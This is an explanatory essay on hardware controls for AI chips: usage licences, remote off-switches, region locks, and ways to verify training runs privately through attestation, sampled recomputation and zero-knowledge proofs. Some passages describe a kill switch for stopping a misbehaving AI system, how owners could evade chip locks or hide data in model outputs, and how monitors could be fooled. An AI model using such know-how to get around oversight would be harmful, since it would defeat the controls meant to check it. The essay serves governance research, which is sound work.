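The nearest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a licensing system already in use. It came with two generations of Intel's Xeon server processors, and customers could pay once to activate a feature or pay according to use. According to Thomas-Krenn's *Intel On Demand*, these optional features included security functions and circuits that speed up particular tasks, such as analysing data held in memory. The rest of the processor worked without a licence.

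Intel seems to have dropped its pay-to-unlock scheme for processor features. The newer Xeon 6 processors don't include it, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, and its public code was archived in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. TechRadar thinks such schemes fail because buyers expect everything in the hardware to work from the day they pay for it. That is plausible, but journalists inferred the end of the scheme from these signs, which poor sales or a change of strategy could also explain.

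Intel On Demand is good evidence that a manufacturer can sell chips whose functions depend on a licence. It is weak evidence about security, because someone who cheated Intel gained only an extra feature on a processor that already worked. Defeating the licence on a smuggled AI chip would make the whole chip usable, and the same method might work on thousands more. The precedent also suggests that customers will dislike usage licences even if the key holder never refuses one.

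### What a licence can require

A chip can check only what it can measure, such as how many cycles it has run, which firmware it has loaded, or how many other chips it is linked to. Key holders would have to check everything else before they sign a licence. They could ask for the results of safety tests on a company's latest model, or for proof that the chips had passed their recent location checks. CNAS (2024) suggested tying these licences to the terms of an export licence, and withholding them from an owner who refused a legally required verification.

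*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for a more elaborate built-in control, distinguishes licences from general rules. A rule on the device, such as a limit on the size of a training run, would normally be the same for everyone, so its writer couldn't easily single out one owner. A licence can target one company for something it did that no chip could detect. Where a device needs a licence for any use, the proposal suggests always allowing a basic set of safe operations to soften the effect.

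There is a good safety reason to leave a licence's conditions open: nobody knows which tests will matter in five years, and a chip may stay in service that long. A 2024 memo on the website of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, recommends "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers" without any change to the hardware.

The same flexibility lets a key holder refuse licences for political reasons, as the agency did to the newspaper group in the earlier example. In Petrie's 2024 design, the file lists a chip, a serial number and an allowance, but not the reason for the decision. Adding the reason wouldn't help, because the chip can't check whether it is true.

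The key holder could put pressure on a chip owner without refusing it a licence. It could give most owners monthly licences but give a troublesome university licences for one day at a time. The university would have to reapply every day and would probably become more careful about what it published. A court would have no refusal to overturn. Petrie suggests that several regulators might have to sign each licence, which would make this pressure harder to apply but not impossible.

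### Whether licences would open up exports

Supporters argue that licences could increase trade. A seller cannot control an ordinary chip after shipping it, so the government has to decide in advance whether to trust the buyer. If the chip's licence needs regular renewal, the government can approve a sale to a less trusted buyer and stop renewing the licence if something goes wrong. On this basis, CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to offer promises about future markets to chip firms that built in the security features, such as a more generous policy towards lower-risk customers in China. In December 2024 CNAS proposed exempting chips with an agreed set of features from new restrictions.

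Licences give only limited control over who uses the chips. If a buyer diverted the 10,000-chip cluster on the first day of a monthly licence, the new user could perform about 10²⁵ operations before the chips stopped, and would keep any model trained in that time. People could also get round a licence by renting chips, as easily as they could get round a location check. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research on these controls, think a government might need "extremely high" confidence in them before it relaxed existing restrictions. They find it more plausible that licences would discourage the government from extending its restrictions to more countries.

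Events so far give the argument little support. On 13 January 2026 BIS stopped presuming refusal for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the most advanced, and began to consider them case by case. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), applicants had to certify, among other things, that the sales would not materially delay American orders. If Ansari is right that no working prototype exists, usage licences can't have played any part in the decision.

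The US government has come closest to the proposed bargain with a requirement to verify where chips are. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how BIS made one type of export authorisation conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that its chips had not left the country they were meant for. The authorisation was part of a wider rule that BIS abandoned in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so it produced no evidence about whether exports would have grown.

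Nvidia has more to gain from exports than anyone, but it doesn't want to accept chip licences in return for looser export restrictions. In August 2025 it declared that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), and argued that such features would give hackers a way in. That worry partly applies to an openly documented licence check, even though it isn't a secret back door, because anyone who stole the signing key could issue valid licences. Representative Bill Foster has planned a bill that would make licences compulsory, but this would give Nvidia no extra market unless the government relaxed its restrictions at the same time.

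The argument for these licences is strongest for a country like Malaysia, where most buyers have no reason to break into their chips and the US government might otherwise restrict sales to all buyers because of a few smugglers. It is weakest for China, where a state laboratory could try to remove the licence check and where the US government has already changed its policy without one.

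## Switching chips off from a distance

A key holder can stop a chip in someone else's building in two ways. In shutdown by command, the chip runs until it receives a signed order to stop. In shutdown by silence, the chip runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so the key holder can stop it by sending nothing. Usage licences work the second way, as does the dead man's handle on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

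### An order or a missing permission

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a switch meant to stop a misbehaving AI system on command when its software safeguards fail. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message, authenticated with a secret key that is also stored on the chip. A small circuit inspects data on its way to the chip's memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the AI model. When the message appears, the circuit checks that it is genuine and new, then stops or slows the chip. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a millionth of a second at the speed of an H100.

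An owner who wants such a switch will keep the monitor connected, but a smuggler will unplug it. Petrie designed his 2025 off-switch to shut a chip down when signals stop arriving, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline.

The two methods also fail in opposite ways:

| Event | Shutdown by command | Shutdown by silence |
|---|---|---|
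| Network outage | Chips keep running, and orders can't reach them | Chips stop when their allowance runs out |
| War | An enemy can disconnect captured chips and use them | Captured chips stop, and so do friendly chips that lose contact |
| Loss of every copy of the key | Nobody can stop a chip, or restart one that has stopped | Every chip stops for good |
| Theft of the key | The thief can stop chips | The thief can run any chip without approval |
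| Collapse of the key holder | Chips keep running, and nobody controls them | Every chip stops unless a successor gets the key |

In the command column, chips escape control whenever something breaks. People who fear uncontrolled development will dislike this, but it may reassure those who fear lasting control, because a key holder that collapses loses its power over everyone else.

A network outage is the easiest of these problems to handle, because a licence that lasts for days can outlast a short cable fault. For longer outages, Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying the files by hand. But in his 2025 design, a chip loses its whole allowance when it loses power, so a power cut during a network outage would leave the chips idle until someone had carried new requests out and new licences back.

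An interruption in signing is more dangerous in wartime, because the signing office becomes a target. An enemy that destroyed the office, or cut it off for longer than the allowances lasted, would stop chips in hospitals and armies on the key holder's own side. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several distant places. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, although requiring several parties to sign together would make one stolen copy less useful.

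The key holder could stop issuing licences even if no one attacked it. A manufacturer could go bankrupt, a legislature could fail to fund the agency, or a court could order it to stop signing. With weekly licences, owners would have about a week to find a solution.

### Thousands of small locks

A single check is a convenient target. If one circuit decides whether the whole chip may run, an attacker with a laboratory only has to change that circuit. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would instead spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each works independently:

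1. When the chip starts, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random number, and the chip sends it out, probably through the owner.
2. The key holder signs a licence for that number and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the factory has built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
4. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

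The last step makes the blocks hard to remove, because each one also does an essential job. A block might add numbers, or route packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. If an attacker cuts out a routing block, packets no longer reach the right place and the chip's results become useless. The attacker has to defeat the check without breaking the job next to it, thousands of times on every chip.

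If an attacker can defeat one block without damaging it 999 times out of 1,000, an attack on a single switch almost always works. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating 10,000 blocks is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. On average, the attacker would ruin about 22,000 chips for each one unlocked. Petrie adds that the parts of a modern AI chip are too small for the most common circuit-editing tools to handle precisely.

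The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

This protection depends on the blocks failing separately. An attacker could open them all with a stolen signing key, or by exploiting one mistake in a signature circuit copied 10,000 times. Petrie therefore wants several designs on the same chip, using different signature methods. Some blocks would use no cryptography and would instead compare a licence with a long secret that the factory had stored in them. Designers would also have to ensure that no useful route through the chip avoided the blocks. To catch sabotage in the factory, inspectors would take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits.

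Ansari points out that the blocks are spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them, a weakness that adding more blocks doesn't fix. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* instead proposes one supervising processor in a sealed enclosure. That processor would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

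Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He treats a hostile state as a harder case, since it may have people inside the chip industry or know of flaws in the cryptography that others don't. The design also requires each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers per request. Owners of isolated data centres may object because they couldn't easily tell whether the numbers concealed their own data.

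### What engineers have built

Petrie's embedded off-switches are still only a design, and he gives transistor counts and an analysis of attacks but no test results. Nobody knows how often an attack on a real block would succeed, so the chance of 1 in 22,000 only illustrates the principle.

Forzani got further with a simpler device. He wrote the switch in the code engineers use to describe a circuit before manufacturing it, and added it to two openly available graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. He confirmed that it accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones, and could switch the chip off and on. He estimated that it would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. He also tried to hide the stop message inside ordinary-looking sentences so that an AI system wouldn't recognise it, but found that the sentences were detectable.

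*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a related device, a gate between a small processor and the circuit that does its AI calculations. El-Hadedy built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A separate authority must approve each job, and each approval works once, so the calculations stop if the authority stops giving approvals. While the device ran a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs. It blocked all 14,700 jobs that El-Hadedy had altered or sent a second time, and it delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds.

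The experiment is good evidence that a chip can reliably block unapproved work with little loss of speed. It doesn't show that the block would hold against a determined owner. El-Hadedy excluded physical attacks and assumed that untrusted software couldn't reset or reconfigure the device, since a reset erases the key and the record of used approvals. A smuggler with physical access to the machine could tamper with the chip and reset it.

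There also seems to be no public example of a manufacturer using this power on AI chips. *'Kill switch'*, Sharma's newspaper column from November 2026, found no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

### Region locks and slower chips

A region lock stops or limits a chip when it leaves the places where its key holder allows it to run. In a paper on AI and national security that Kellerman quotes, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose combining the lock with ping-based location verification, so that a chip moved to an unauthorised area would "automatically deactivate or limit its functionality".

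The server would time the chip's reply, as in an ordinary location check, and sign a licence only if the chip was close enough. A chip that received no licence would shut down, so the region lock would stop chips that can't reach the server as well as those that have moved.

Locking a chip remotely requires a more precise location than reporting where it is. Kellerman describes a start-up's test that located an H100 to within 500 km by having it exchange pings with Google's data centres. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so with that margin a key holder would have to stop lawful chips in Hanoi or let some in southern China run. An investigator could check an uncertain reading by visiting, but a lock has to either stop the chip or let it run.

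Whoever maintains the list of permitted places can also change it. If a government fell out with Malaysia, it could remove the country from the list, and every locked chip there would stop working at its next renewal, without any decision about individual owners.

Slowing a chip is a milder penalty than switching it off, and it affects heavy users most. Suppose a key holder cuts a group of chips to 10% of their speed. A training run that would have taken 30 days now takes 300. A hospital program that uses 5% of a chip's capacity carries on as before, but a chat service that needs 80% can handle only an eighth of its customers. The key holder can hinder large training runs without knowing what anyone is computing, but this also harms every other heavy user.

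Chips can also be designed to slow down when they receive no signal, as in RAND's version of the usage licence. At a tenth of full speed, small medical or industrial programs could keep running through a cable fault, but a large stock of stolen chips would also remain useful.

### Nvidia's case against any switch

Nvidia published its objections to kill switches in August 2025, shortly after China's internet regulator had questioned it over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists uses of its processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and casino machines. Nvidia argues that a switch built into hardware would be a flaw customers could never remove, and that a hacker who found a way to use it could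 stop all of these systems. In its view, good security layers several safeguards so that no one failure can shut a system down, whereas a switch creates a single point of failure.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications while giving the government access through stored copies of the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws, and users lost confidence in it. Nvidia also compares an off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

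Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the proposals. Most of the machines on Nvidia's list don't contain the data-centre chips that advocates want to control, so a lock on the H100 and its successors wouldn't affect a CT scanner, though a hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service could still lose that service. The Clipper Chip is also an imperfect comparison, because it let officials decrypt people's communications, while an off-switch doesn't need access to data.

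The central point about a shared flaw still holds after these corrections, and it is strongest against shutdown by command. If one key controls every chip, anyone who steals it can shut them all down at once. Using a different key for each batch, as Petrie recommends for licences, would limit the damage. With 5 million chips in 100 equal batches, one stolen key would affect 50,000 chips.

If chips shut down when they stop receiving licences, someone who steals the key can run chips but can't stop anyone else's. To stop a hospital's computing, an attacker would have to block new licences until the hospital's allowance ran out, destroy every copy of the key, or find a bug in the locks. Accidents may be the larger danger. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the security blocks could stop legitimate use, and a flaw in the silicon would be much harder to repair than one in software. He expects manufacturers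 to control the risk with the same tests they use on other parts of a chip.

### The power that suppliers already have

Supporters of built-in controls can reply that customers already depend on distant companies. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, so it could in principle release an update that disabled them. Cloud companies can close a customer's account, and five of them own most of the world's AI compute. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals and airlines.

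For anyone who rents computing, the reply is convincing. A start-up on Amazon's machines can already lose access to them, and an off-switch would let a second company or agency cut it off too. The start-up's one advantage now is that it can move to another provider, which wouldn't help if a single key holder controlled every provider's chips.

The reply is weaker for organisations that own their chips. Nvidia distinguishes a switch from updates that customers knowingly choose to install. A careful owner can test an update on a few machines, postpone it or refuse it, and the chips keep running, whereas refusing a licence renewal would stop them. Nvidia's rules are becoming less voluntary, though, as some foreign cloud firms must now use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia presents the tool as a way to verify the identity and location of chips, not to stop them.

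### Tractors, chip factories and fighter jets

The clearest precedent comes from farming. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. They moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the harvesters would not start because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN's only source for this was a local contact it didn't name. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) adds a public confirmation from Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose equipment was also stolen.

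It is less certain who sent the signal. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade publication, credits the dealer, while The Drive (2022) noted that the reports didn't identify the sender. It is also unclear how long the locks held. CNN's contact said that the thieves had found consultants in Russia to bypass them, and that the machines were worth money as spare parts anyway. DW mentions that some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian software to get around John Deere's repair restrictions. The case shows that remote locks can stop thieves from using expensive equipment immediately, but it offers little evidence of what a state laboratory could do with months to work on them.

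The evidence about chip factories is weaker. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cited unnamed people who said ASML could remotely shut off its most advanced machines at TSMC. According to the full story, which TechCentral republished, ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability, and the shutoff would work through the company's regular servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The report is credible because several people apparently knew of the ability, but no company has confirmed it and nobody is known to have used it. A switch may not be necessary, because the same people said the machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts.

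The remote kill switch said to be in the F-35 fighter jet is a rumour, though the worry behind it is real. In early 2025 European newspapers discussed whether the United States could disable the jets it had sold to allies. Belgium's defence chief and the Swiss defence department said they knew of no such ability, and on 18 March the Pentagon's programme office denied it outright, as Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* reports. Everyone who issued a denial had reasons to calm the public, but TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, which criticised the programme, also found no evidence of a switch.

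TWZ worried that Washington doesn't need a kill switch. Foreign F-35s depend on American spare parts, on sealed components that only certain facilities may repair, and on mission data files that American laboratories prepare. Without these, a fleet would lose much of its combat ability and gradually stop flying. The United States has already used its position in the programme. In 2019 it expelled Turkey for buying Russian air-defence missiles and withheld jets that Turkey had paid for. Israel is the only buyer to have negotiated the right to run its F-35s outside the American network, with its own software and heavy maintenance, though it still needs foreign parts.

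AI chips depend on their maker much less than fighter jets do. Large numbers of smuggled Nvidia chips run in China without the company's official support, which is why export officials are interested in off-switches. Suppliers can already disable jets and ASML's machines by withholding parts, so a switch would mostly speed that up. But a switch in chips that a customer owns outright would give the key holder a power that no supplier has now.

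## Checking how chips are used without seeing the work

A licence that counts clock cycles treats a training run and a month of answering customers' questions the same. To tell them apart, a regulator has to learn something about the work, but the owner usually has good reasons to keep it secret. Researchers have proposed several ways to give the regulator a few reliable facts while hiding the rest.

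### What each side wants

Suppose a country requires companies to report every training run above 10²⁵ operations, and to test each model for its ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it. An inspector wants to know how much computation went into a company's model, whether the company tested that model or a weaker one, and whether the chips did any large job that the company didn't report. The company might also have a data centre nobody knows about, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Checks on known chips can't rule that out, so inspectors would also need sales records and intelligence work.

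The company wants to hide its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. It also wants to protect its training data, its methods and its customers' questions. Secrecy matters even more if the inspector works for a rival state.

Monitoring chips from outside would reveal little about the owner's work, but it also proves little about how the chips are used. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those results came from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an owner who disguises the work. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that harmful and useful training runs use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Even perfect software of this kind therefore couldn't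 tell them apart.

The main proposals all use fingerprints like the one a chip calculates from its firmware during attestation. Changing one digit of a file changes its fingerprint. In practice nobody can make a second file with the same fingerprint, or reconstruct something as large and unpredictable as a model from its fingerprint alone. A company can therefore hand over a model's fingerprint today and prove next year that it had exactly that model, while keeping the model to itself. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

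### Measuring inside the chip

The H100 already has part of what an inspector would need. Its "confidential computing" mode, used with a suitable main processor, runs a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read, and the hardware signs a statement of which program is running. Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, suggest using this to test models. A test could work like this:

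1. The company and the inspector agree on a test program, and both read its code.
2. The company loads its encrypted model into the protected area, and the inspector loads her encrypted questions.
3. The program calculates the model's fingerprint, asks the questions and works out a score.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprints of the program and the model, and the score.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the model's fingerprint with that of the model the company sells.

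The company never sees the questions, and the inspector never sees the weights.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, this protection slows a language model with 8 billion weights by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all. But the survey notes that the makers of such products accepted weaker resistance to physical attack in return for speed, so an owner who opens the machine remains a threat. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a state with ample resources.

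An attestation signature proves only which program is running. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that a protected area doesn't by itself stop that program from sending data out over the network. Both sides therefore have to read the code first.

Measuring a training run is harder, because thousands of chips share the work. When Petrie and three colleagues published *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Nvidia's protected mode didn't yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though the company had suggested its next generation would. In their design, the supervising "guarantee processor" in the sealed enclosure can read all instructions and data going in and out of the AI chip.

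If a run uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 chips, each guarantee processor counts its own chip's share, signs the figure and sends it, encrypted, to the others. Together they add up the shares and release one signed statement that the run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the total to the inspector. In principle, the processors could also report how much data the run used, how many weights the model has or how it scored on a test. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third paper in the series, includes these among the claims that states should be able to verify. If such chips were scarce, states could use them only to test finished models.

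A state has little reason to trust a signature from a chip its rival made. Petrie and his colleagues therefore want the whole design to be public and inspectors to take apart samples to check that the finished devices match it. The second paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), separates the guarantee processor from the enclosure, partly so that different parties could make them.

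Petrie and his colleagues are confident that some variant can work, but they expect very high physical security to take several years and think early versions may have to compromise. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chip could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method they examined, though owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

### Recording a run and repeating parts of it

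An inspector can rely less on the chip if somebody repeats part of the work elsewhere. Shavit's paper, from March 2023, was an early detailed plan for doing this, and it takes its title from a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The plan has five steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in his example, each chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory.
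2. The firmware records a fingerprint of the copy where the owner can't change it. The owner keeps the copy.
3. The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded fingerprints.
5. The owner matches each fingerprint to a transcript. A secure computer repeats random stretches of that run to see whether the transcript really leads to those weights.

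The weights have to be copied at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless ones just before each copy. The inspector doesn't need to see the transcript herself, as long as she trusts the computer that repeats the run.

Shavit presented the plan as a set of open problems, two of which remain serious. Nobody has shown that an owner couldn't forge a convincing transcript. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and firmware can't reliably identify the jobs it should record. Shavit concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for now, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor.

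The secure computer is a separate problem. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of chips that both sides guard physically. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states. For a cheaper check on older AI chips, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a protected area in a processor next to them. That processor is much slower than the AI chips, so it recomputes only a few randomly chosen training steps. If a result differs too much from the AI chips' result, it stops the training. Otherwise, it signs a certificate at the end. The design checks only whether training added enough random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data.

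*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the recording out of the chips. A device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would take a fingerprint of everything that passes. The inspector could later pick fingerprints at random and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

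The device contains no processor that both sides have to trust. The inspector receives fingerprints through an optical fibre, and a passive splitter gives the owner the same light, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device also overwrites spare fields in each packet with random numbers, because an owner could hide messages there. It makes each random number by combining one number from each side. Both sides commit to their numbers before revealing them, so neither can control the result.

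Cankaya and colleagues haven't built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Other companies' packet-processing software comes much closer to that speed. Somebody would also have to guard the building against hidden radios and other secret connections.

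### How many parts to check

Random checks are affordable because of a simple piece of arithmetic. Let *f* be the share of the work that breaks the rule and *m* the number of parts that the inspector picks at random. Each part has a chance of 1 − *f* of being innocent, so all *m* are innocent with probability (1 − *f*)^*m*. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

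If 1% of the work breaks the rule and the inspector checks 300 parts, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The formula doesn't include the total amount of work. The 10,000-chip cluster from the licensing example does 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. If, optimistically, the records let the inspector repeat any single chip-hour by itself, she would need to repeat 300 chip-hours, which a server with eight similar chips could finish in about a day and a half.

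Smaller violations need many more checks:

| Share of work that breaks the rule | Operations hidden per month by the 10,000-chip cluster | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10²⁴ | 29 |
| 1% | about 10²³ | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 10²² | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 10²¹ | 29,956 |

Cheating at 1% for three months would provide about as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, by Shavit's figure. But the inspector would have three chances to catch the cheating, and the probability of missing it every time would be 0.049³, or about 1 in 8,500.

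Shavit applied the same idea to whole chips. If an owner had 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to examine roughly 770 of them a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, they would have to examine about 24,000, nearly a quarter of the owner's chips. Strictly, his guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the size of the limit.

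He also estimated that monitoring the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 230 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Together, they would have twice the computing power that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. The estimate still looks reasonable for the inspections, but it leaves out the staff and computers needed to repeat the runs.

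The formula is correct only if the owner hands over the fingerprints before learning which parts the inspector will choose, and if each check recognises any violation in the part it examines. If checks recognise violations only half the time, 300 of them have a 78% chance of catching the 1% cheater, and the inspector needs about 600 to get back to 95%.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. Repeating an honest computation can give a slightly different result, because many chips working together may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the last digits. If honest work fails one check in a hundred, an inspector who makes 300 checks has a 95% chance of accusing an honest company. To keep that chance down to 3%, honest work must fail only one check in 10,000.

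Inspectors can allow for small differences, and *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training that a company has bought from a provider, sets the allowance from measurements of normal variation. But any allowance could be used to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a provider could conceal about 0.1 bits in each word or word fragment that a model produces. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 of these a second, the hidden data would total 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical results every time would prevent most of this concealment. DeepSeek has published such software for running one of its large models, so this problem looks easier to solve than the problem of the secure facility.

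The formula also covers only the work that the owner recorded. Inspectors could look for unrecorded work by comparing the chip-hours declared with the chip-hours available. If the cluster's declared jobs add up to 6.5 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, the missing 700,000 could supply about 10²⁴ operations, and at that rate the owner could pass 10²⁵ in ten months. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how heavily the chips were used, along with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three don't depend on new technology, but nobody knows how often they would work.

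Detection also has to come early enough to deter cheating. Petrie and his colleagues summarise a simple model in which states keep an agreement if quick detection limits a cheater's chance of winning the AI race to 75%, everyone puts the risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race at 10% or more, and winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as today's balance of power. A short calculation roughly reproduces these limits. Let the balance be worth 1, and defeat or catastrophe 0. Cheating is then worth 0.9 (the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × 0.75 (the chance of winning) × 1.5 (the value of winning), or about 1.01, which is barely more than keeping the agreement. If slow detection raised the cheater's chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2. Monthly inspections that catch a training run only after it has finished may be too slow, since by then the cheater has the model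 and can copy it.

### Proving a statement and nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner writes the model's calculation as a very long list of equations and commits to the hidden values that solve them. The inspector then sends random challenges about those values. An owner whose values don't solve the equations will almost certainly fail these challenges.

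The method works because checking a calculation can take far less computation than doing it. Most of the computation in an AI model is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. In a procedure called sumcheck, the inspector checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, using a new random number in each, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The owner still has to go through all the terms, and the proof needs extra steps to keep the values hidden.

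The most relevant prototype dates from October 2026. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove how well a secret model does on an auditor's test:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores would be acceptable. The company fixes the equations for its model.
2. The company commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them.
4. The company runs the model, reports the score, and proves that the committed weights produce it.
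5. The auditor checks the proof.

The company can't tune the model to the test, because it committed to the weights before seeing the texts. For a text of 512 word fragments, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor checks the proof in less than half a second. For the 13-billion-weight model, proofs for 1,000 texts would take one chip a day and a half.

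These figures leave out part of the calculation, so a complete proof would take longer. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, each text would take nearly three hours for a model with a trillion weights, and a single chip would run out of memory at a much smaller size. The company also proves the score of a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original. And the company sees the test texts, which could be a serious drawback if they concern biological weapons.

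The proof doesn't show how the company trained the model, because proving that still takes far too much computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey with new measurements, reports that proving one step of fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model with extra data) takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. The equations use large whole numbers that AI chips handle badly, and the owner has to account for every intermediate result. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving a single step took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fitted on one chip only because the software handled the model one layer at a time. If proving a full training run also took 1,000 times as much computation, a cluster that trained a model in 30 days would need 82 years to prove it.

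Proving what a finished model produces may be improving faster. In the survey's list, zkAgent proves about three word fragments per second of the output of GPT-2, a very small model. A company's blog post reports that a system called Attestable proves 53 per second for a model with 31 billion weights, using one H100. Xia and colleagues include this result but warn that nobody has peer-reviewed it. If the claim holds up, the computing required would no longer be a strong objection to proving a model's answers, though it would still be one for training.

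*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation but gives less certainty. The owner commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation, then reveals only a few of them along random paths. The inspector again relies on sampling, but doesn't need a secure facility or a trusted chip. The revealed results do give away a little of the owner's data.

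### What the inspector still learns

Each design hides the weights but gives away other facts:

| Design | Timing | Scale | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement inside the chip | When each chip signs a statement | Whether a run passed a limit, and how many chips signed if they report separately | The chip's key, which a registry can link to its owner |
| Fingerprints and recomputation | When the chips recorded their weights | How many chips the owner has, and roughly how busy its data centre is | Serial numbers, and the places inspectors visit |
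| Zero-knowledge proof | When the owner produced the proof | The model's structure, and so its size, in Liang and colleagues' design | The company that made the commitment |

An inspector can learn more from the answers she gets than from the checking method itself. If she can ask repeatedly whether a run used fewer than some number of operations, she can halve the possible range each time. Ten questions would narrow the total to within a thousandth of the original range. Guarantee processors that kept the exact figure secret would then protect very little, so an agreement would have to fix the questions in advance.

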